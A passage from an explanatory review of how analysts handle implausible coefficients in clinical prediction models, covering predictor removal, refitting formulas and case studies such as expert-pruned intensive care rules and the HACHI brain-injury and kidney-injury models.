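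The team had the best evidence for removing five curves for partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how quickly blood clots. One of them assigned a lower risk to patients whose blood clotted very slowly. The team identified a cause by examining the distribution of the values, in effect comparing periods. The hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019, so the old curves would not apply to new patients.

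Most of the other decisions relied on judgement alone. For example, one curve showed a raised risk when the hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) was between about 25% and 28.5%, but a lower risk just below that range. The team thought this contradicted medical knowledge, since risk should rise as hematocrit falls. But doctors give transfusions when the level falls far enough, which could produce this shape. Adding transfusions to the model could have tested this explanation.

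Hegselmann and colleagues report that the team's members tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and were more inclined to trust the model when a curve was hard to understand. They expect that another team using the same criteria would often make different choices.

They measured performance on the most recent patients using the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative for rare outcomes. Random guessing would give a precision-recall area of about 0.06.

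| Model | Precision-recall area | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| 80 curves and 5 surfaces | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| 67 curves, after the inspection | 0.119 | 0.680 |

The inspection improved performance relative to the model with 85 items, which Hegselmann and colleagues write suggests better generalisation. But the surfaces had made that model worse, and leaving them out would have done slightly better than the inspection. Removing the 13 single-feature curves changed the AUC by 0.001 and lowered the precision-recall area by 0.011, about half the standard deviation between repeated fits, so the inspection neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt. Hegselmann and colleagues also tested the approach on the MIMIC-IV records from Boston, but retrained the model there, so the test can't show whether the removed curves would have failed at another hospital.

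### Checking only the surprises

The Münster team looked at every curve, but analysts more often investigate only the coefficients that look wrong. Scientists in general do this. *Worries grow about repeatability of scientific studies* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) describes a study of 165 experiments in three molecular biology laboratories. When results didn't match expectations, the scientists blamed how they had run the experiment, rather than their theory, 88% of the time. The physicist Saul Perlmutter points out in PsyPost's *blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research* that if people search for errors only after a surprise, their conclusions drift towards earlier results.

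Checking only implausible coefficients leaves errors in place wherever they happen to produce a plausible one. In an audit of 1,000 patients' records by Lotspeich and colleagues, for example, the index of ill health had the expected association with hospital visits, so the coefficient didn't look suspicious. But the auditors couldn't find many of the recorded blood pressures and other vital signs in the charts. The extraction program was written as if staff took vital signs at every appointment, and when they hadn't, it copied the values from another visit.

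Auditing only surprising coefficients also makes it hard to know what causes the surprises, because extraction errors may be just as common behind unsurprising ones. Suppose reviewers audit the features behind ten surprising coefficients and find serious errors in four. If they would also find serious errors behind four in ten unsurprising coefficients, the audit provides no evidence that errors cause surprises. If they would find them behind only one in ten, the evidence is fairly strong. Reviewers can only tell which is true by auditing some unsurprising coefficients as well.

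Most of the audit can still reasonably go to features with surprising coefficients, since charts take a lot of work to review and a feature with a reversed sign may do more harm than one whose effect is a little too large. Reserving perhaps a fifth of the audit for randomly chosen features would be enough to show whether errors are widespread.

Blind analysis addresses the other half of the problem, which is that analysts can stop when the answer looks right. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) recommend it for science generally. A computer alters the data so that researchers can't see their real results until they have mostly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). For a clinical model, a colleague could multiply each coefficient by 1 or −1 at random before showing the table to the analyst. The analyst would then have to choose the fever threshold and decide whether to include caesareans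 without knowing which choice makes fever look harmful.

Software can check every coefficient, surprising or not, but the errors it reports also need checking. Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra eight original stroke models and altered copies, eight of which had a reversed risk factor. It found the reversal in 21 of 24 runs, and the three misses were all on the smallest reversal. Across all the models, a program could check 113 of its reports of a wrong direction, and 91 of them failed the check. A simple script with a list of established risk factors found all eight reversals, and none of its reports failed. For a readable model, it is even easier to compare each sign with a list that doctors wrote in advance, which applies the same check to every coefficient on the list.

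## Removing the predictor and whether it helps

McInerney and colleagues suggested removing a predictor whose coefficient contradicts an expert's expectation, but they didn't test whether this improves predictions for new patients. Whether it does depends partly on the other coefficients, because features that overlap with the removed one can take over much of its effect.

### What removal does to the other coefficients

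In the earlier example of two overlapping features, A has a coefficient of −0.28 and B has 0.72, and together they explain 28% of the variance in the outcome. An analyst who distrusts A's minus sign could drop A and refit the model. B's coefficient would then be 0.50, and the model would explain 25% of the variance. If the analyst instead set A's coefficient to zero and left B's at 0.72, the model would explain only 20%.

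The coefficient of 0.50 follows from the omitted-variable formula:

new coefficient of B = old coefficient of B + (old coefficient of A × slope of A on B)

0.50 = 0.72 + (−0.28 × 0.8)

The slope is the average increase in A for each one-unit increase in B. In a model with more features, the slopes come from regressing A on all the remaining features together. Each remaining feature then takes over part of A's effect in proportion to its slope.

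If every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the losses in explained variance are also easy to calculate:

loss without refitting = (coefficient of A)² = 0.077

loss with refitting = (coefficient of A)² × (1 − r_AB²) = 0.028

Refitting avoids 64% of the loss because B accounts for 64% of the variance in A. If A and B had a correlation of 0.95, refitting would avoid 90%. This helps if the model will be used at the same hospital. But if the analyst removed A because its correlation with the outcome was spurious, the refitted model still contains most of the spurious pattern, now in the coefficients of features that nobody has questioned.

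These formulas are exact for linear regression. In a logistic model, dropping a feature can change the other coefficients even if it is uncorrelated with the remaining features, usually by moving those coefficients towards zero.

Removing a predictor without refitting can damage a model in ways the AUC doesn't show. In the logistic version of the example, the AUC is 0.645 with both features and 0.638 with B alone. The second figure is the same whether B's coefficient is refitted (0.50) or not (0.72), because both values rank the patients in the same order. However, the coefficient does affect the predicted probabilities. A patient two standard deviations above zero on B should have 2.7 times the odds of the outcome of a patient at zero, but the model without refitting gives 4.2 times.

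Whether removal helps at another hospital depends on what is different there. The table shows how much of the variance each version of the linear model, trained at the first hospital, would explain at each of three hospitals. At the second, A and B have the same correlations with the outcome but correlate only 0.5 with each other. At the third, B still has an effect of 0.72, but A no longer has any effect of its own.

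| Version of the model | Original hospital | Less overlap | A's effect gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both features | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Drop A and refit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Set A to zero, no refitting | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Each version performs best at one hospital. Refitting does worse than zeroing at the third hospital because it mixes A's old effect into B's coefficient. An analyst with data only from the original hospital can't tell which column applies.

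Removal may also fix only part of the problem. In the invented pneumonia example, dropping asthma would raise an asthmatic's predicted risk from 6.5% to just under 10%, but the risk at home is 20%.

### When removal reverses another sign

Removing a predictor with an implausible coefficient can make another coefficient implausible. *A result on the sign of restricted least-squares estimates* (Leamer, 1975) showed that, in linear regression, deleting a predictor can't reverse the sign of a coefficient whose absolute t-value is larger than the deleted predictor's.

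The reason is visible in a formula for the remaining coefficient, measured in its original standard errors:

remaining coefficient after deletion = t_remaining − ρ × t_deleted

Here ρ is the correlation between the two coefficient estimates. Because ρ lies between −1 and 1, the second term can outweigh the first only if the deleted feature has the larger t-value. Even then, the sign reverses only if ρ is large enough and has the right sign. Giles (1989), in *Coefficient Sign Changes When Restricting Regression Models Under Instrumental Variables Estimation*, credits later authors with deriving a sufficient condition.

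Analysts who prune several features at once need to be more careful. Suppose one feature has a t-value of 2 and two others have t-values of 1.8. The estimates for those two are uncorrelated with each other, but each has a correlation of 0.6 with the estimate for the first. In units of its original standard error, the first coefficient falls to 2 − 0.6 × 1.8 = 0.92 if either of the others is deleted. Deleting both takes it to 2 − 2 × 1.08 = −0.16, reversing its sign, which neither deletion could do alone. A doctor should therefore reread the whole refitted model after removing a group of features. This matters even more with a lasso or ridge penalty, because Leamer's rule is about ordinary least squares.

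### Intensive care rules that clinicians disputed

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, tested removal on records of 24,508 intensive care cases from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. They used RuleFit to turn 17 features into 126 if-then rules for predicting death in hospital. Fifteen clinicians then rated every rule on a five-point scale, judging whether patients who met its conditions were at higher or lower risk than patients overall. They saw the typical values and ranges for both those patients and all patients, but not how many had died. Rating all the rules took them 41 minutes on average.

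The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and by the actual death rate, and measured disagreement as the gap between the two ranks. The comparison is fair because both rankings reflect raw associations. But the clinicians never judged the coefficients, so a rule whose patients die about as often as the clinicians expected would pass this test even if its coefficient had the wrong sign.

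When Gennatas and colleagues examined the rules with the widest gaps, they found several kinds of problem:

- **A miscoded coma score.** The clinicians expected patients with the lowest scores to die more often than they did. The database had given the lowest possible score to patients with a breathing tube, whose responsiveness staff couldn't assess. In a later version of the data, 19% of intubated patients died, compared with 28% of patients who had a low score and no tube.
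- **Oxygen values filled in with the average.** One feature was the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air the patient breathes, which is high when the lungs work well. It was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had replaced each missing value with the mean, 332.6. Two of the disputed rules had cut-offs just above that number, so they left out everyone with a filled-in value. Most of the patients who did have a measured value were intubated. Above one of these cut-offs, 13% of intubated patients died, compared with 4.6% of the others.
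- **Misjudgements by the clinicians.** They overestimated the risk for patients over about 74 whose other measurements were fairly normal. They underestimated the danger of high blood urea and high bilirubin, which earlier research had already linked to death.

The clinicians' judgement about age may still be right for 80-year-olds in general if doctors send only the fitter ones to intensive care.

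Gennatas and colleagues then removed rules in order of disagreement, regardless of its cause. This could remove both a rule that relied on the miscoded coma score and a rule that correctly treated high urea as dangerous. Removal lowered the AUC on held-out patients from the original data, but removing the most disputed rules raised it on later data. The AUC on the later data fell again when only the 53 least disputed rules were left.

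One of the two later datasets contained the same patients as the original, including those in the training set, but the database's maintainers had rebuilt many of the values from the raw records. It tests whether a model still works after the coding changes, but not whether it works on new patients. The other dataset contained new patients from 2008 to 2012, which makes it a better test, though they came from the same hospital.

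The experiment also doesn't establish how many rules to remove, because the best number was visible only in the later data, which an analyst building a model wouldn't have. Gennatas and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the number requires a separate validation set, ideally from another institution. They add that if the validation patients resemble the training patients, and there are enough of them, the analyst will conclude that it's best to ignore the clinicians entirely.

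Removing the oxygen rules would probably not have removed the information about which patients had breathing tubes. The researchers could predict intubation from the other features with 97% accuracy, so a refitted model might recover much of the same pattern from them.

#### Shrinking disputed rules instead of deleting them

Gennatas and colleagues also tried a softer version that keeps every rule but penalises the disputed ones more heavily. It is a ridge regression in which the penalty on each rule's squared coefficient has the weight

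1 + γ × |gap between ranks| / (SD + 4 × largest SD)

SD is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings of that rule, and γ controls how much their opinion counts. Suppose γ is 1 and the largest SD for any rule is 1. If the ranks for a rule are 45 places apart and its SD is 0.5, its weight is 1 + 45 / 4.5 = 11, compared with 1 for a rule that nobody disputes. The formula limits the influence of agreement among the clinicians to about 20%.

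The pattern was the same as with deletion. The model did best on the original data with no penalty, but giving weight to the clinicians' opinions helped on the later data. With a penalty, the analyst doesn't have to decide which rules to delete, but still has to choose how strong the penalty should be, which also requires data from another source.

### Children coming off ventilators

In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) applied the method to children in intensive care. Their model predicts whether a child will successfully come off the ventilator 12 hours later. They trained it at one unit and tested it there and at a second, with 1,092 patients in total. RuleFit selected 46 rules, and 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists each spent about 20 minutes judging them. The researchers divided each gap in ranks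 by the standard deviation of the ratings, so that the same gap made a rule count as more disputed when the clinicians agreed with one another.

The original model had an AUC of 0.817 at the first unit and 0.791 at the second. The table shows how each change affected it, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Change to the model | AUC change, first unit | AUC change, second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Drop 1 rule | −0.003 (−0.008 to 0.002) | +0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |
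| Drop 3 | −0.003 (−0.009 to 0.003) | +0.007 (0.002 to 0.013) |
| Drop 5 | −0.004 (−0.011 to 0.003) | +0.006 (0.0004 to 0.012) |
| Drop 7 | −0.008 (−0.015 to −0.001) | +0.006 (−0.0004 to 0.012) |
| Drop 10 | −0.009 (−0.016 to −0.002) | +0.003 (−0.003 to 0.010) |
| Drop 11 | −0.009 (−0.016 to −0.002) | +0.004 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| Penalise disputed rules | −0.005 (−0.013 to 0.003) | +0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |

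As in the adult study, removing the predictor made the model slightly worse where it was trained and slightly better elsewhere. A gain of 0.007 means that the model correctly orders about seven more of every 1,000 pairs of cases, where each pair has one success and one other outcome. Digitale and colleagues say that the differences are unlikely to be clinically meaningful.

Nearly all of the gain came from removing a single rule, which described children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. None of the training cases that matched the rule ended in success 12 hours later, so it ranked lowest of the 46 in the data, while the clinicians ranked it 43rd, among the most favourable. The rule didn't hold up, since 20% of matching cases succeeded in the first unit's test data and 40% at the second unit. Every pruned version leaves it out, so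 the six gains at the second unit do not independently confirm one another.

The clinicians may have rejected this rule for the wrong reason. Digitale and colleagues suspect the clinicians misread "12 hours" to mean that a child was ready to come off the ventilator after only 12 hours. An analyst might have suspected the rule without the clinicians' help, because a success rate of exactly zero often comes from a small group.

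Another weakness of the design is that the original model kept its lasso coefficients, whereas the researchers refitted every pruned version with a ridge penalty. They don't report a ridge model with all 46 rules, so part of the 0.006 gain from dropping one rule could be due to the change of penalty.

The second unit was also an easy external test because it belongs to the same academic health system and uses the same brand of record software, and some of the clinicians who judged the rules may have worked there. Without a third dataset, Digitale and colleagues couldn't choose how many rules to drop before testing the result, so they reported every version. That is honest, but it makes the best version's 0.007 a somewhat optimistic estimate.

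Some of the disagreements could also come from a mismatch between the question clinicians were asked and the outcome in the data. The clinicians judged a child's chance of coming off the ventilator successfully, but in the data, a child whom nobody had tried to take off counted as not a success. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that the model mainly predicts when clinicians decide to try.

### A warning system that experts also rewrote

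Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) report the largest reduction in rules, in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*. They trained a random forest on second-by-second vital signs from intensive care patients in Guangzhou to warn of dangerously low blood pressure or oxygen within three hours. They extracted 3,198 rules from the forest and used a lasso to cut these to 389. After expert review, 180 remained.

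Wang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of events the system detects with the share of its alerts that are correct. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both shares are high. On the hospital's test patients, the score rose from 0.48 for the forest to 0.52 for the 389 rules and 0.56 for the final 180.

The last increase does not isolate the effect of removal. After the selection, a panel of 15 experts looked at the cases that had triggered each of the 180 rules and changed or added conditions. The researchers then searched for new thresholds to suit the rewritten rules. Any of these steps could have raised the score, and there is no separate result for the 180 rules before the rewriting.

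It's also unclear why the study removed so many rules. The stated criterion excluded a rule if all three reviewers gave it the lowest score and it was in the least accurate third. At most 130 of the 389 rules could meet that criterion, but 209 were removed. Wang and colleagues say they also excluded rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling, which may account for some of the additional removals. Since the main criterion required poor accuracy as well as poor plausibility, the study provides little evidence about the effect of removing an implausible rule that predicts well.

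The researchers had also used the test patients to choose settings for the original forest, which probably inflates all three scores. This matters less when comparing the 389-rule and 180-rule sets, since both came from the same forest and the experts worked only with training data.

On American patients from another database, the final system had an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.46 for the forest at its default threshold and 0.48 at a threshold chosen to maximise F1. This is a proper external test of the whole system, but against the forest rather than the 389 rules. The final system's median warning came 20 minutes before the event, compared with 40 minutes for the forest at the tuned threshold. The forest at that threshold also detected slightly more of the 2,529 events (1,109, compared with 1,045 for the final system).

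### Image models with planted faults

Better evidence that people can choose what to remove comes from outside medicine. A concept bottleneck model scores an image for named concepts, such as "whiskers" or "stripes", then predicts from those scores, often with a sparse linear model. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) developed a way to convert an existing image network into this kind of model, then let people remove concepts from it.

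Each of nine tasks contained a planted spurious correlation. In one task, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, but none of the test pictures of keyboards did. Thirty volunteers who worked in machine learning, and who didn't know what the planted correlation was, saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. On average they deleted 3.65 concepts per task, in 34 seconds.

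| Change to the model | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 0.620 |
| Delete the same number of concepts at random | 0.604 |
| Delete the concepts that volunteers chose | 0.719 |
| Delete the best concepts, chosen using test data | 0.740 |
| Retrain on pictures like the test pictures | 0.824 |

This is the most convincing of the removal experiments because it also tested random deletions. Deleting concepts at random slightly lowered accuracy, so the volunteers' gain of 0.099 must have come from their choice of concepts. Every volunteer improved the models on average, and 26 of the 30 improved them in at least six of the nine tasks.

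The conditions were unusually favourable, though, because every model had a serious planted fault and anyone can see that a cat isn't part of a keyboard. A doctor who sees a surprising coefficient for apical lucency doesn't know whether the model has a fault. The table also covers only the class with the planted fault, so the edits could have made the models worse at recognising the other classes.

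A concept that looks irrelevant may still improve the predictions. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, point out that the correct output often isn't a linear function of the concept scores. In a linear model, correlated concepts then compensate for one another to keep accuracy high, which can bring irrelevant concepts into the model. Deleting one of these without refitting would bring back the errors it had been correcting.

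Yuksekgonul and colleagues also compared ways of pruning a concept already known to be spurious. Across ten tasks, deleting the concept raised accuracy by 0.029. Deleting it and then enlarging the remaining positive weights to restore the original total raised accuracy by 0.093. For example, if the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and the 3 is deleted, this rescaling changes the others to 4 and 2. Rescaling needs no data, unlike refitting, but it can make the model much worse if the deleted weight is negative. In the example of features A and B, rescaling would raise B's coefficient from 0.72 to 1.00, and the model would no longer explain any of the variance. Refitting would instead lower the coefficient to 0.50.

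Removal worked less well when the model could get the same information another way. In a hybrid version that also used the original network's internal features, the two kinds of edit raised accuracy by only 0.017 and 0.058. The researchers suggest that traces of the spurious concept remained in those features, much as a remaining predictor can take over part of the effect of one that was removed.

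People may also disagree about what to remove. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), users' choices agreed 97.9% and 82.4% of the time on two image tasks with one kind of concept model, but only 51.4% and 44.8% with post-hoc models. This may be because the concept scores in post-hoc models don't always measure what their names suggest. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that several such models were only marginally more accurate with meaningful concepts than with random ones. If a score named "cat" doesn't reliably measure cats, a person who deletes it because of its name may be deleting something useful. Doctors face the same problem when a feature comes from a poor extractor.

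### A triage model that responded as much to random edits

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that editing concepts did more harm than good in Steerling-8B, a language model whose calculations pass through a layer of 33,732 medical concepts. The model had to read short patient descriptions and recognise those that needed urgent action. Of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician, it detected 47 and missed 85.

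For each case, the researchers suppressed the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of danger. This fixed 17 of the 85 misses but broke 25 of the 47 correct detections, so the number of correct detections fell from 47 to 39. Suppressing random concepts fixed 26 misses and broke 29 correct detections, leaving 44. The difference between targeted and random suppression was not statistically significant (p = 0.84).

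Basu and colleagues explain that the concept layer contributed very little to the model's output. More than 99.9% of concept scores were below 0.01, and hazard-related concepts had almost the same average scores in detected and missed cases. The model apparently reached its answers by other routes, so changing the concepts had no targeted effect.

Random variation may explain most of the changes. The language model chose its words partly by chance when it gave the baseline answers. If it had answered every case again, with a 36% chance of detecting each danger, it would have detected about 30 dangers it had missed before and missed about 30 it had detected. The random edits produced close to those numbers. Running the model twice without edits would have measured this variation.

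This result has little bearing on pruning a short logistic regression. The researchers chose concepts for their association with danger, not because a doctor found their weights implausible. Also, a logistic regression's prediction depends only on the weighted sum of its features, so deleting a feature always changes the prediction for patients who have it. The study is a useful warning for anyone editing named concepts inside a larger model, where the readable concepts may have little effect on the output.

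### Would removing random rules have worked as well?

Neither of the two studies of disputed clinical rules reports how well the model predicts when the same number of rules are deleted at random. This matters because a smaller model can predict better regardless of who chose the deletions. In linear regression, dropping a feature and refitting improves predictions on average if the feature's true coefficient is less than one standard error from zero, because estimating such a small coefficient adds more error than leaving the feature out. A model with 126 rules may well contain many such coefficients, especially when there are few patients.

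Gennatas and colleagues report that models using only the less disputed rules reached their best performance on the later data with about 400 training patients, while models using all the rules needed about 800. They present this as a benefit of clinical knowledge, but a model with fewer rules would normally need fewer patients even without clinical knowledge.

There is some evidence against this explanation. The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the models on the later data, and removing rules worsened performance on held-out patients from the original data. If the full model's only problem had been its size, removal should have helped in both cases. So the clinicians probably identified some rules that were vulnerable to the change in the data. Random deletion might still have achieved part of the gain, because if many rules relied on the miscoded coma score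 or the filled-in oxygen values, a random selection would have included some of them.

This comparison would be easy to make for the children's model. It has 46 rules, so the researchers could try dropping each one and see where the clinicians' choice ranks. There are 15,180 ways to drop three rules, and a random sample of 1,000 would be enough. If 300 of those raised the AUC at the second unit by at least 0.007, the clinicians' choice would be unremarkable. If only five did, that would be good evidence that the clinicians knew something the training data didn't show.

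In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) applied language models to hospital discharge notes to predict death within 30 days. They broke down the models' internal features into thousands of simpler ones, and another language model labelled each of these as related to mortality or as an artefact, such as a section heading or a separator line. Blocking the artefacts during training improved predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features, as a control, made them worse.

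This shows that the choice of features matters, but the control is too easy to beat. Blocking features related to mortality should hurt a model that predicts mortality, whereas blocking a random selection might have made little difference. Compared with ordinary training, blocking artefacts raised the AUC in five of the eight main comparisons and lowered it in three, with changes from −0.003 to +0.026. All the notes came from the same Boston hospital, so the experiment can't show whether the edited models would do better where doctors lay out their notes differently.

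## Repairs other than removal

An analyst can remove a predictor without knowing why its coefficient looks wrong. This is convenient, but the cause often remains in the data. An analyst who has some idea of the cause can choose a repair that suits it:

| Suspected cause | Repair | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction error | Reword the question or extract again | The note contains the answer | A silent note still counts as a "no" |
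| Leaked information about the outcome | Exclude the contaminated patients | The analyst can find them all | Uneven exclusion creates a new false pattern |
| Unrecorded treatment | Add the treatment to the model | Some similar patients went without it | Nobody knows its value at the time of the prediction |
| One hospital dominates the data | Reweight the patients | One set of coefficients can serve every hospital | The compromise suits none of them |
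| Chance | Constrain the sign or direction | The expectation is true of the adjusted association | The real cause was something else and remains |
| Local quirk in a risk curve | Edit the curve by hand | The editor knows the right shape | No data support the new shape |
| Mistaken expectation, or a correlation that holds only for some uses | Keep the coefficient and restrict the model's use if necessary | Users know the limits and respect them | People start using the model for other decisions |

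### A brain injury model in four rounds

Feng and colleagues tried several of these repairs while building their five-feature model for children with head injuries. Their system, HACHI (Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments), uses a language model to list the key phrases in each note and a regression to find the phrases most associated with brain injury. The language model turns these phrases into yes-or-no questions and answers them for every patient. HACHI then fits a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, goes through the five questions in turn, and replaces one whenever a new question gives a higher AUC on validation patients.

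After each run, people review the results and change the instructions, the data or the procedure. Here the team was a children's emergency doctor, a data analyst and three data scientists. They started with 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without, from the Oakland and San Francisco campuses of a children's hospital.

| Round | Change | AUC | Features and coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.92 | Loss of consciousness 2.70, brain bleed 1.74, neurological event 1.58, note mentions a coma score 1.23, seizure-free 1.10 |
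| 2 | Questions reworded, contaminated patients excluded | 0.90 | Loss of consciousness 3.46, normal coma score and at least two years old 1.50, seizures 1.04, altered mental status 0.82, cranial nerves intact −0.65 |
| 3 | Signs must match a language model's expectation | 0.90 | Loss of consciousness 4.34, history of mild brain injury 1.41, swelling at the back of the head 1.21, vision changes 1.07, memory intact −0.53 |
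| 4 | Campuses weighted equally | 0.91 | Loss of consciousness 1.58, with smaller weights for normal gait, head trauma, headache and altered mental status |

The team found the first AUC surprisingly high and was suspicious of two features. One was whether the note mentioned a coma score, which reflects what the doctor wrote rather than the child's condition. The other was a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn of from a CT scan, but the model is meant to help them decide which children to scan.

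The team had tried to prevent such leaks by using only the history and examination section of the doctors' notes, and only those triage and nursing notes written before the scan. But many children had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis or scan results, and some notes mentioned scan results despite the filter. In *More Than "Means to an End"*, Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on HACHI, suggest that the team might have caught the leak earlier if everyone had been able to see the timing of the notes.

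For the second round, the team excluded the contaminated patients, which reduced the number of children with brain injuries from 400 to 304. They also began every question with "Does the note mention the patient having...", so that it would ask about the child. On the cleaned data, the first model's AUC was 0.88 instead of 0.92. The comparable AUCs for the four rounds are therefore 0.88, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91.

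The Oakland campus is a referral centre, and many of the children sent there have no diagnosis yet. The model needs to work for them, so children from other hospitals were kept in the data, although excluding them all would have been simpler.

Exclusion can distort an odds ratio if the analyst applies it differently to injured and uninjured children. Suppose 40% of injured and 20% of uninjured children come from another hospital, which gives transfer an odds ratio of 2.67. In both groups, 80% of the transferred children have already had a scan. If the analyst excludes only the injured children with earlier scans, because their notes mention a bleed, 68 of every 100 injured children remain, and 8 of those are transfers. The odds ratio falls to 0.53, and transfer looks protective. Excluding the uninjured children with earlier scans as well would restore the odds ratio to 2.67.

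#### Two campuses

In the third round, the model's AUC was 0.93 at Oakland but only 0.71 at the other campus, Mission Bay. The gap was not apparent from the overall AUC of 0.90 because three quarters of the patients were from Oakland. Loss of consciousness, the strongest feature, separated injured from uninjured children well at Oakland but not at Mission Bay. The team found this plausible because Oakland is a trauma centre that receives sicker and more selectively referred children.

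They then gave the two campuses equal total weight, so that each child from Mission Bay counted about three times as much as one from Oakland. The AUC stayed at 0.93 at Oakland and rose to 0.86 at Mission Bay, according to the version published in June 2026. The January preprint by Feng and colleagues had reported 0.80 for Mission Bay. Both figures are clear improvements over 0.71, but the search also chose different questions under the new weights, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from better coefficients and how much from better features.

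Weighting reduces precision. If 450 patients from one campus and 150 from the other get equal total weight, an average over all 600 is only about as precise as an unweighted average over 450. Weighting also can't make a single coefficient right for both campuses if, for example, the true coefficient for loss of consciousness is 4 at one and 1 at the other. Separate coefficients would solve that problem but would need more patients from the smaller campus.

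Sivaraman and colleagues describe the reweighting as a decision driven by values, which seems right. Weighting every child equally is also defensible and would favour Oakland. The data can show how each choice affects the two AUCs, but not how much a loss at one campus should count against a gain at the other.

### Did the sign rule fix a cause or hide a symptom?

In the model, a normal coma score multiplied the odds of brain injury by 4.5 for children aged two or older. Doctors expected it to lower the risk, because a normal score means that a child is fully alert. Between the second and third rounds, the data scientists changed the search to accept a new question only if its coefficient had the sign that a language model predicted. The coma score disappeared from the model, and the AUC stayed at 0.90.

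Feng and colleagues don't explain the odd sign. Given the first round, the most likely cause is that the rewording hadn't worked. The answer to "Does the note mention the patient having a normal coma score?" is "no" both for a child with an abnormal score and for a child whose doctor didn't record one.

Suppose doctors record a score for 60% of injured children and 20% of the others, because they record it when they are worried. Of the recorded scores, 80% are normal among the injured children and 95% among the uninjured. The question then gets a "yes" for 48% of injured and 19% of uninjured children:

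odds ratio = (0.48 / 0.52) / (0.19 / 0.81) = 3.9

Among the children with a recorded score, however, the odds ratio for a normal one is (0.80 / 0.20) / (0.95 / 0.05) = 0.21, so a normal score is strongly reassuring even though the feature makes it look dangerous. "Seizure-free", another reassuring finding, may have a positive coefficient for the same reason, since a doctor is more likely to write that a child has had no seizures after a worrying injury. But intact cranial nerves had the expected negative sign in the second round, so this mechanism doesn't always reverse the sign. Overlap with altered mental status might also explain the coma score's sign.

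If unrecorded findings caused the implausible coefficient, the sign rule hid the problem without fixing it. The remaining questions still count a finding missing from the notes as a "no", and the rule would catch this only when it reversed a sign. Allowing three answers (normal, abnormal and not recorded) or using only children with a recorded score would address the cause.

Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians could answer the five questions at the bedside, without a language model. A clinician can check any child's gait, so "no" for normal gait would mean that the gait was abnormal, whereas in training it also covered children whose notes didn't mention gait. This mismatch probably does little harm for gait, because the coefficient is only −0.22. It would be serious for a feature like the coma score in the example, since a clinician who correctly answered "yes" for an alert child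 would nearly quadruple the child's predicted odds of brain injury.

The rule also would not have caught the worst problems in this project. The coefficient for a brain bleed had the expected sign, so the rule would have allowed the leak. Loss of consciousness had the expected sign too, although in the third round its coefficient implied an odds ratio of 77 and the feature worked poorly at Mission Bay. If the team had written down an expected range for each coefficient, instead of only a sign, the coefficient for loss of consciousness would probably have fallen outside its range.

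The rule's advantages were that it took little effort and gave doctors a model they could accept. At a threshold chosen to catch about 90% of brain injuries, the share of uninjured children whom the model correctly cleared rose from 62% (95% interval 51% to 88%) in the second round to 75% (33% to 89%) in the third. The intervals are wide and overlap, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Because the expected signs came from a language model, the rule could also have rejected a correct coefficient that contradicted a common mistake in medical texts.

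"Head trauma" is one of the final five features, which is odd because nearly every child in the data had a head injury. To explain its coefficient, the team read the language model's answers and found that about 5% of the children had no reliable history, such as an abandoned child whom staff suspected of having an injury that nobody saw. The coma score's coefficient should have been checked in the same way.

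PECARN, the rule that emergency doctors most often use to decide which children need a scan, had an AUC of 0.75 on these patients. A model based on a list of risk factors from OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature, had an AUC of 0.85. The final HACHI model is better than both on these data. However, the team could see the results on held-out patients after each round and revise the procedure, so the figures from later rounds may be somewhat optimistic. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) says the researchers still plan to test HACHI's models in real clinical settings.

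### Kidney injury after surgery

Feng and colleagues also used HACHI to predict kidney injury within seven days of general surgery, with 800 patients who developed it and 800 who didn't. This time they wanted models with ten features, and they tested each one on patients from the original period and on others from April to December 2024.

| Round | Change | AUC, original period | AUC, later period |
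|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Add features of the surgery, ask for more specific questions | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Define each question with examples, suggest medications | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The biggest improvement came after the team supplied missing variables. The original instructions covered only the patient, although the type of operation often matters more. In the first model, low hematocrit had a coefficient of −1.01, which seems to make anaemia protective, but doctors generally regard it as a risk factor for kidney injury. The feature dropped out once the search could use surgical features. The missing surgery data may have caused the unexpected sign, but the search may also have simply found ten better questions.

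In the third round, the team worried that two doctors might answer a vague question such as "is the surgery high-risk?" differently, so they required questions to include examples, such as an expected blood loss of more than 500 mL. The AUC rose by 0.03 in the original period and fell by 0.01 in the later one. The clearer questions are probably still worth having, because clinicians may have to answer them by hand. HACHI's users can currently change only the general instructions, but Sivaraman and colleagues think it may be important to let them edit individual feature definitions directly.

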